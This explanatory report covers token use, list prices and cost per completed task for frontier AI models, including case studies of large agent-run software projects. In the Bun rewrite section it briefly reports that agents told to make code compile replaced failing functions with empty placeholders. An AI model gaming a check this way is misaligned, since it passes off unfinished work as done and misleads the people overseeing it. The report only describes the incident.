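# Token efficiency in frontier AI models and the falling cost of a completed task

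## Tokens, prices and what a task costs

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a short word or part of one. The companies that run these models for others charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. The list price is the published price per million tokens. It covers inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, rather than training it. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper saved as a PDF is about 125,000.

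Each family of models splits text into tokens by its own rules, so token counts from different companies are only roughly comparable. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to route requests to the cheapest suitable model, found that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B split the same prompts into about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's GPT models.

Current models reason in text before they answer or act, and providers bill these reasoning tokens at the output rate even when they hide them from the user. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. The share is lower at low effort settings and on tasks that require long written answers.

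Answering a question can take a single call to the model, but software work takes many. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, called a turn, the model specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so on every turn it has to reread the instructions, the files and its own earlier steps. All of that text is its context, which grows as the run goes on.

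Providers reduce the cost by storing context they have already processed. When the next turn includes the same text, they bill it as a cache read. The rate for a cache read is a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Putting text into the cache costs 25% more than the input price for five minutes' storage and double the input price for an hour's.

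Buyers can also influence how much a model writes. Anthropic's guide *Effort* describes an effort setting with five levels, from "low" to "max". The setting affects everything the model generates, including reasoning and requests for actions, but Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 through its Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks combined into one score. At low effort, the model wrote 13.1 million tokens and scored 58, compared with 143.7 million tokens and a score of 66 at max.

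More effort makes an agent more expensive to run because the model writes more on each turn and takes more turns, rereading the context each time. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) found that more reasoning raised the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points, for about $0.90 more per episode. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had little room left to improve, gained 2.3 points for an extra $1.30, which more than doubled its cost.

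### What one attempt costs

An agent's bill has three parts, because new input, cached context and output each have their own price.

> cost of an attempt = new input × input price + cache reads × cache price + output × output price

Reasoning tokens are part of the output term, and the buyer pays for them once. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that keep their earlier reasoning with agents that drop it, and computed their costs from the same three terms.

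Suppose an agent working on a software task reads 200,000 new input tokens, rereads 5 million tokens from the cache across its turns, and writes 100,000 tokens. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, and the total excludes the surcharge for writing to the cache.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Cache reads | 5,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
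| Output | 100,000 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| One attempt | 5,300,000 | | $6.60 |

Output makes up less than 2% of the tokens here but about 60% of the cost, while cache reads make up 94% of the tokens and 15% of the cost. Without a cache, those 5 million tokens would cost $40 at the ordinary input price, and the attempt would cost $45.60. The example ignores the surcharge for storing input in the cache, which would add 40 cents if all the new input were stored for five minutes.

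The total number of tokens, then, is a poor guide to the bill, and so are the two prices that people usually quote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, a quarter more than Fable 5.2 on both. Its cached input costs $1, five times as much. With exactly the same token counts, the attempt would cost $12.00, or 82% more. (In practice the counts would differ, and OpenAI charges higher rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens.)

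### What a completed task costs

The buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this. If a model has the same probability of solving a problem on each independent try, the average number of tries up to and including the first success is one divided by that probability.

> expected cost per completed task = cost of an attempt ÷ success rate

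At a 60% success rate, the agent in the example needs 1.67 attempts on average, so a completed task costs $6.60 ÷ 0.6 = $11. At 30% it would cost $22. At zero the cost is infinite, because no number of attempts would complete the task.

Benchmarks usually calculate the cost per completed task from their records. *SkillJuror* (2026), for instance, divides the spending on all attempts by the number that passed. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, used a similar calculation to put GPT-6 Astra at $17.46 per solved task, from an estimated total of $3,003. The cache served 62.2% of the model's input tokens in that run.

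The formula assumes that failures are detected, which often isn't true in real work. Automated tests can detect them cheaply for some code, but when an engineer has to read the result, the cost of each attempt should include the engineer's time. In the example, adding a $50 review to each attempt raises the cost of a completed task from $11 to about $94.

The attempts also have to be independent, with the same chance of success each time. This is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task but not for a mixed batch, where the easy tasks are completed early and the hard ones remain. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, which is two attempts per completion. Nine in ten of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying the failures once raises completion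 only to 59%, and the average rises to about 2.5 attempts per completion. If every task had a 50% chance, the retry would raise completion to 75% and the average would stay at two.

The effect is large in recorded runs. Huang reanalyzed four runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. A single attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks, at $0.70 per completed task. Allowing up to four attempts raised the completion rate to 70.0% and the cost per completed task to $1.32, and each additional task completed on the fourth attempt cost about $10. Every retry started from scratch, so an agent that could learn from its failed attempts might do better. Still, a figure like the $11 above is safer for comparing models on the same tasks than for budgeting the last few tasks in a backlog.

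### How tokens, list price and cost come apart

A model that uses fewer tokens or has a lower price per token is often no cheaper to use.

A model can use the fewest tokens and still cost the most to run. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 generated 48 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro. Testing Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,498, while GPT-5.1 cost $859 and Gemini 3 Pro $1,201 because their tokens were much cheaper.

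The opposite case, a low list price with a high bill, is also common. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run, a price reversal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher. On one competition math problem, both models found the right answer by a similar route, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335, nearly all of them reasoning. When the researchers set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared. A May 2026 revision added tests of agents, where 32% of comparisons were reversals and the number of turns was a second major cause.

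Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that these comparisons ignore whether the answers were right. Moon tested models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, and divided each model's total cost by its number of correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 problems at about 2.5 cents per correct answer, while Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. When a cheap model almost never fails, an expensive model's higher success rate cannot make up for its price. The ranking reverses on tasks that the cheap model cannot do at all, however low its price.

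Moon's results also show why a small cost difference in a single small test deserves little weight. Claude Sonnet 5 cost 15% more per call when the request asked for high effort than when it left the setting out, and the statistical interval for the difference excluded zero. But high effort was the documented default, and Anthropic states that leaving the setting out has exactly the same effect as asking for high effort. Chance or the order of the calls is therefore a likelier explanation than a real difference in what the buyer got. Costs also vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues saw reasoning tokens differ by up to 9.7 times when they repeated the same question to the same model.

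A new version of a model can cost more per task even when its prices fall. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it kept the input and output prices the same and cut the price of cache reads by 75%. At max effort, the average cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, the average would have been about $5.16. This average includes unsolved tasks, and the score rose from 62 to 66, so the cost per solved task probably rose somewhat less.

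### Score against cost

A buyer deciding whether Fable 5.1 was worth the extra money has to look at score and cost together. The usual way is to plot score against cost per task, with one point for each model at each effort setting. The points for a single model form a curve that tends to rise steeply at first and then flatten, as additional tokens improve the score less and less.

Some points on the chart are bad buys because another point offers a higher score for less money. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, where a higher score always costs more. Four results that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026 show this.

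| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |

Fable 5 is off the cost-performance frontier, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting both score higher and cost less per task. Among the other three options, a higher score costs more. Going from 63 to 65 adds 38 cents a task, and going from 65 to 66 adds another $1.04.

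A model can be on the frontier at one effort level and behind it at another. Opus 5 did well at high scores, but at low effort Artificial Analysis placed it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Results also depend on the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office work, Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task at high effort and $17.79 at max, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, while Fable 5 cost $22.30 and ranked below Opus 5 at both settings. The index also changes over time. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at low effort at $2.37 per task in one comparison and $4.47 on another page, where the model's scores also differ. Costs per task are therefore comparable only within one version of one test.

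### Three different questions

"Is AI getting cheaper?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One way to compare successive models is by how many tokens they use on the same task. This measures token efficiency and does not take prices into account. The comparison is fair only if the models reach the same result, since a model that stops before finishing the task also uses fewer tokens.

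The cost of a fixed result is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a set score or finishing a set task. On the chart, it is the cost at the point where a horizontal line at that score meets the frontier. Erol and colleagues define the same idea for a single problem as the lowest cost per correct solution across all available models. A new model cannot raise this minimum as long as the old ones stay on sale at their old prices. The minimum will therefore almost certainly fall over time, so the rate of decline is of more interest.

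Frontier spending is the cost of running the newest, strongest models on the hardest tasks they can do. It is high and need not fall, because the tasks get harder as the models improve. The price of a given score can fall and the price of the highest score can rise within weeks of each other. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, the price of scoring at least 62 on the index fell from $3.14 a task to $2.34 or less. By September, the highest available score had risen from 63 to 66, and the price of achieving it had risen from $2.34 to $3.76 a task.

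## How many tokens successive models use on the same task

New models can often match an older model's score with far fewer tokens. Their total use doesn't necessarily fall, because each generation can also work for longer, and buyers who pick the highest effort setting tend to get better results from longer runs. In comparisons of successive models at their top settings since late 2025, the newer model has used anywhere from two-thirds fewer tokens to about 70% more.

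Most independent counts come from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model on the same benchmarks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing output tokens per task, at first by dividing a model's total output tokens by the number of tasks in its Intelligence Index. Its newer method, described in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, averages across benchmarks, giving each the same weight it has in the index. Both methods count reasoning tokens but exclude input tokens, which make up most of the total. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis recorded 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens on the index, a ratio of 31 to 1.

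### The same score with fewer tokens

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, needed far fewer output tokens on SWE-bench Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the new model at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher with 48% fewer tokens. Each Opus 4.5 output token cost 1.67 times as much ($25 per million against $15), so the model's total output cost about 60% less at medium effort and 13% less at the highest effort.

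The saving did not appear on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) found no large difference in output tokens between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, although Opus 4.5 scored 7 points higher. Opus 4.5 used 60% more output tokens than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1 (48 million against 30 million). The cost of running the index still fell from about $3,100 to $1,500 because Anthropic had cut the price per token by two-thirds.

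These results are compatible because a model can use far fewer tokens than its predecessor to fix bugs without using fewer on physics problems. Anthropic counted tokens on one coding benchmark, while Artificial Analysis ran ten benchmarks that also covered physics, general knowledge and long documents.

Token use fell similarly in OpenAI's coding models. GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly used 44,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, 52% fewer than the 92,000 GPT-5.2-Codex used. It is hard to tell how much of that reduction a user would see without knowing the effort settings behind the two numbers.

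The fall looks larger over a longer span. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Scoring about 27% on it reportedly took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were about three times as expensive. Part of the drop in tokens also comes from switching to a larger model rather than from eight months of progress, since o4-mini was a small, cheap model and GPT-5.2 was a full-sized one.

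### Fewer tokens at a higher price

OpenAI has twice released a model that used fewer tokens than its predecessor but cost more to run. The first was GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at the xhigh setting, it used about 40% fewer output tokens on the index than the model it replaced, but the run cost about 20% more, so the cost per output token roughly doubled. GPT-5.5 also scored higher, moving OpenAI from a three-way tie at the top of the index to a three-point lead.

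GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has input, output and cache prices 2.5 times those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told business customers that it had trained Astra to complete work "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", at a lower cost per task. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had a 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3% for Sol, and used "substantially fewer output tokens". Astra also scored higher than Sol on a set of computer-use tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

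One reported reduction in token use is 70%. If that held, output would cost 75% as much as before, even at 2.5 times the price per token (0.3 × 2.5). The independent results in the table are less favorable. They come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), with both models at max effort. The last row divides the change in cost by 2.5 to give the change in token use, with each kind of token weighted by its price.

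| Sol to Astra, max effort | Coding Agent Index | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 to 62 | 47 to 53 |
| Astra's cost per task | $7.09 | $3.26 |
| Change in cost per task | about +15% | about +60% |
| Change in price-weighted token use | about −54% | about −36% |

On the coding index, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol, close to the reported 70% cut. If every kind of token had fallen by two-thirds, the cost per task would have dropped by 17%. It rose by 15% instead, so at least one kind of token must have fallen by much less. The token saving was smaller on the general index, which covers more varied work.

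OpenAI's claim of a lower cost per task therefore fails when both models run at max, but it holds up better when they are compared at the same score. Every effort setting of Astra, from low at $0.82 per task to max at $3.26, was on the Intelligence Index's cost frontier, so no setting of Sol could match any of Astra's scores for less money. A buyer satisfied with Sol's results could probably get them for less by running Astra at a lower setting. Running Astra at max would cost more than running Sol at max but give better results.

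Some of Astra's token savings lowered the quality of its work, so token counts alone can make a worse result look like an improvement. On GDPval-AA, a test based on real office tasks, Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, compared with 45 for Sol. Its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons of models' work, was about 45 points lower.

### Successors that use more tokens

Token counts can rise without any change in how a model works. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, and it breaks the same text into more pieces. If it split both a file and the model's answer into 20% more tokens, the buyer would pay 20% more for the same answer at an unchanged price per token, even though the model had done no extra reasoning. Comparing Opus 4.7 with an earlier Claude model by token count therefore understates the newer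 model's efficiency.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 used a similar number of tokens to its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on coding tasks at their default settings, and got better results. The two models' prices were the same.

Claude Sonnet 5, which followed in June 2026, wrote about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 at max effort and took about three times as many turns on two tests of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). It scored 6 points higher, and its cost per task roughly doubled to $2.29. The two models had the same standard prices, so the 40% increase in output can't explain the doubled cost. Spending on input must have more than doubled, as one would expect when an agent takes more turns and rereads its context on each.

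Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task at full price, about 15% more than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8's tokens were two-thirds more expensive. Buyers paid less at first because Anthropic sold Sonnet 5 at a one-third discount until September. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Sonnet 5 at $1.53 per task, in line with the discount, and Opus 4.8 at $1.80. When the discount ended, Sonnet 5 became the more expensive of the two per task.

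Whether Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses more tokens than Opus 4.8 depends on the effort setting. At max effort, it cost $2.03 per task, 13% more than Opus 4.8 at identical token prices, and scored 61 compared with 56. On AA-Briefcase, the test of longer office projects, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 averaged 103 turns per task and Opus 4.8 averaged 55. But one or two steps below max, Opus 5 could beat Opus 4.8 on the index at a lower cost. Claude Fable 5.1 also used more tokens than the model it replaced.

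Token use has stayed flat, risen and fallen across successive Google models. Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly as many tokens on the index as its predecessor and scored much higher at the same price, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In the cheaper Flash line, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, from the same outlet, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash generated more tokens than Gemini 3 Flash at three times the price. It cost more to run on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google says its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, uses "up to 17% fewer output tokens", according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). The 17% is a best case, so the average saving could be much smaller.

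### The models of late 2026

For the most recent releases, prices and costs are easier to find than token counts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5* that this figure applies to default settings and combines lower prices with fewer tokens per task. Anthropic cut most prices by 20% and the price of cache reads by 60%.

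The share of the saving that comes from using fewer tokens depends on the share of the old bill spent on cache reads. The table shows this relationship, assuming that Opus 5.5 cuts its use of every kind of token by the same percentage.

| Cache reads as a share of the Opus 5 bill | Saving from lower prices alone | Cut in tokens needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| A quarter | 30% | 14% |
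| Half | 40% | None |

Vonk also reports Anthropic's statement that cache reads make up most of the cost of coding and other agentic work. For such work, the price cuts alone would account for the whole 40%. The announcement is therefore consistent with anything from almost no cut in tokens to a 25% cut, with almost no cut more plausible for agents.

Opus 5.5 at max effort used 260 million output tokens to run the index, about three times the median for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis. The run cost $5.98 per task.

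Fable 5.2 followed in November, with input and output prices a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic reported that it scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, with both models at xhigh effort. These scores can't be used to compare token efficiency without token counts, because developers can change how much work an effort setting calls for, so the two models may have used different numbers of tokens.

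Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, released weeks earlier, and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The lower cost could come from fewer tokens or cheaper ones. OpenAI has replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which entered the index in second place, but its rank doesn't show how many tokens it uses. It remains an open question whether the new models use fewer tokens than their predecessors.

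### Open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have tended to use more tokens than closed ones. Nous Research, which develops such models, reported in 2025 that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models on the same questions, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The extra tokens can cancel much of the savings from a lower price per token.

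The most token-efficient models were still closed in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) plotted scores against output tokens per task for models that scored at least 25 on its index. Four closed models formed the frontier. GPT-6 Astra occupied most of it, with Claude Fable 5.1, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at the ends. When Artificial Analysis plotted scores against cost instead, the frontier included Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

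The best open-weight models could therefore compete on cost per result while using more tokens, because their tokens were cheap. This comparison covers only the most efficient models at each score, so it can't show whether the average open-weight model still uses 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as a closed one. The answer may differ for simple questions, where Nous Research found the widest gap.

### What spoils the comparisons

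The effort setting can change a model's token use more than a new generation does. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five settings on the version of the index in use in November 2026.

| GPT-6 Astra's effort setting | Output tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| Medium (the default) | 18.2 million | 52 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 |
| Xhigh | 32.3 million | 55 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 |

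Max effort used more than five times as many tokens as low effort. Going from xhigh to max increased token use by 68% and raised the score by 2 points, while the step up to xhigh used 26% more tokens for no visible gain. A developer can therefore make its new model look much more token-efficient by comparing it at medium effort with its old one at max. Opus 5 sometimes even scored worse at max than at a lower setting, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

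Setting names are not comparable across companies. On the same version of the index, Opus 5 wrote 128 million tokens at max, more than twice Astra's total. Astra also defaults to medium and Opus 4.8 to high, so a buyer who switches between them without adjusting the setting changes both the model and the effort level.

Customer testimonials often mix settings in this way. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, a legal software company reports that Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 with 26% fewer tokens, but it compared lower effort levels on the new model with max effort on the old one. A trading firm reports a seventh of the reasoning tokens on its own benchmark, and another customer reports a third fewer turns on financial models. These reports may all be accurate, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and the reports contrast with the results on AA-Briefcase, where the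 number of turns nearly doubled at max effort.

Revising an index can change its results as much as a new model can. On OpenAI's launch page, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level on the Intelligence Index, at 61.2 and 60.9. Artificial Analysis first concluded that Astra used fewer tokens for similar performance but that its higher price outweighed the saving, as recorded in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On September 4, a day after the launch, Artificial Analysis removed a science test on which the best models had nearly reached the maximum score and added two tests of professional work. Astra's lead grew to 4 points, and it was 6 in the comparison of September 9. Astra still cost more, but it now scored clearly higher than Sol, although neither model had changed.

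The reported cost per task also changes over time. In July, Opus 5 at max effort scored 61 and cost $2.03 per task. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* listed a score of 44 and a cost of $11.82 per task, nearly six times as much at the same list prices. Astra's cost rose from $3.26 to $6.24 over two months. Harder tests lengthen some models' runs much more than others', so no single factor converts old figures into new ones.

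These pages list 260 million tokens for Opus 5.5 and 128 million for Opus 5, but the totals are not comparable. The first comes from version 4.3.2 of the index and the second from the later version, which uses different tests.

Developers also choose which benchmarks they publish, and they can choose the setting for each. OpenAI's launch table reports each model's best score at any effort level, and it shows Astra ahead of Sol on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, by 74.1% to 72.7%. Artificial Analysis ran both at max effort and found Astra behind, at 68% to 72%. Selective reporting also affects token counts, where it is harder to detect because developers who claim "fewer tokens" on one benchmark usually omit the counts from the others.

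### Whether there is a trend

The safest way to look for a trend is to compare results from the same tester, on the same version of a test and at similar settings. The table lists six such comparisons, all from Artificial Analysis. The newer model scored higher in each.

| Step | Test and setting | Tokens used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Intelligence Index, reasoning on | +60% | −52% |
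| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index | about the same | same list price |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Intelligence Index, xhigh | −40% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | Intelligence Index, max | +40% | about +100% |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | Intelligence Index, max | +70% | +20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index, max | −67% | +15% |

Token use rose in three of these six comparisons, fell in two and stayed level in one. Both falls came from OpenAI models, but with so few cases, that could reflect different company goals or just the choice of pairs. The cost of a run fell clearly only once, when Anthropic cut its price by two-thirds. A forecast that each new flagship would use, say, 40% fewer tokens at full effort would have been wrong about most of these releases, including the Claude models, whose token use rose.

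Token use falls much more consistently when the score is held fixed. One comparison can be made within the November version of the index, without converting between versions. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 43 with 10.3 million output tokens, at $1.42 per task. Opus 5, released only six weeks earlier, scored 44 at max effort with 128 million tokens, at $11.82 per task. For almost the same score, Astra used about a twelfth of the tokens and cost about an eighth as much, although its price per token was twice as high.

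The size of that gap can't be read as a rate of progress, because the two models come from different companies with different tokenizers, and Opus 5 at max was in a range where extra tokens add little to its score. The same objection applies to the FrontierMath result and, less strongly, to Opus 4.5 at medium effort. Each comparison pairs a newer model at an economical setting with an older or weaker one that needed many tokens to reach the same score. Buyers can make that switch and save money, but the savings on these three pairs range from about 60% to almost 90%. The evidence supports a large fall in the tokens needed to match an earlier model's result, but it is too irregular to support a steady percentage per generation.

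## Tokens and money spent on whole software projects

Most of the benchmark tasks in the previous section cost a few dollars each. Building or rewriting a whole program costs anywhere from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, and since early 2026 a few developers have published their token counts for such projects. Most of these projects ran once, with one model, so they show what a project cost at the time, but not how fast that cost is falling. In a few tests that gave several models the same large task, some newer models used several times as many tokens as their predecessors, and others used about half as many.

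### A C compiler for $20,000

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how he had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini kept the setup simple. A script started an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 with a prompt to pick a piece of the problem and solve it, then started a fresh session when the agent finished. Agents claimed tasks by writing short text files, so that two of them wouldn't do the same work. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access.

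Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests that showed the agents whether they were making progress. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files while the new compiler handled a random selection, so different agents ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

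Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion input tokens and wrote 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler with 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can build Linux for three processor families, as well as the PostgreSQL database, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The compiler is not a replacement for GCC. It calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors because the code it generates for that stage is over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimization on, it generates slower code than GCC does with every optimization off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.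 Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini gives costs only for Opus 4.6, so the comparison shows when the project became possible but not how its cost changed.

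The published token counts explain only part of the bill. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), and Opus 4.6 presumably cost the same. At those prices, the output cost $3,500. The 2 billion input tokens would add at most $10,000 at full price, leaving about $6,500 unexplained. If they included cache reads, which cost a tenth as much, the gap would be larger. Carlini's input count most likely excludes cache reads. About 13 billion tokens of cache reads would account for the difference, or 8 billion if all the new input also incurred the 25% surcharge for cache storage.

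### Rewriting Bun for $165,000

Anthropic bought Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the Zig programming language into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines, not counting comments.

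Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it would fail, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

The agents needed supervision. Early on, they ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner watched the runs for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

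Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that worked for both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every check on six platforms. By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed, and the rewrite had fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

Sumner's token counts account for the bill. The prices below are CodingFleet's listed prices for Fable 5, $10 for input and $50 for output, with cache reads at a tenth of the input price.

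| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Cache reads | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | | $165,500 |

Sumner puts the total at "around $165,000". That excludes Sumner's time and all work after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, and cheaper cache reads account for three-quarters of the saving.

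Cached tokens may explain the compiler's unexplained $6,500. Bun's agents read about 104 cached tokens for every token they wrote. At the same ratio, the compiler's agents would have read 14.6 billion cached tokens, slightly above the 8 to 13 billion that would account for the gap.

### Tokens generated and tokens kept

Very little of what an agent writes ends up in the finished program. At roughly 10 tokens a line, the compiler's 100,000 lines come to about 1 million tokens. The agents wrote 140 million, or about 140 for each token in the finished compiler. The Bun rewrite added 1,009,272 lines, or about 10 million tokens, for a ratio of about 70 to 1. The line length is a guess, and at 15 tokens a line the ratios fall to about 93 to 1 and 46 to 1.

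The other tokens go into reasoning, commands, reviews, notes and code that a later version replaced. In the Bun project, the first draft was a small part of the work. On the first day, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines, which at 10 tokens each is a little over 1% of the project's output tokens. None of that draft worked. Most of the remaining time went into fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the tests that failed.

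Estimating a project's cost from the length of its finished code therefore gives a figure hundreds of times too low. Ten million output tokens cost $500 at Fable 5's prices, and the Bun rewrite cost about 330 times that. The compiler cost $20,000, which is 800 times the $25 its finished code would cost.

The drop from 140 to 70 is not evidence that models became more efficient between February and May. Bun's agents had a complete program to translate, whereas the compiler's agents had to design one. The projects also used different models and different harnesses (the programs that run the agents and pass work between them). The ratio is also a flawed measure of efficiency because agents can improve it by writing longer code than the job needs.

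### Cursor's browser and database

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run some of the largest agent projects. In January 2026, it had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over 1 million lines of code in close to a week. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own interface to a different software framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful human review.

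The browser was buggy and incomplete, and Fortune (2026) described such runs as expensive. Lin gives no dollar figure, only a total of "trillions of tokens" across the agents. Even at 20 cents per million tokens, the price of a cache read on Fable 5.2, each trillion would cost $200,000. The browser can't serve as a baseline for later models because it was unfinished and its total cost wasn't stated.

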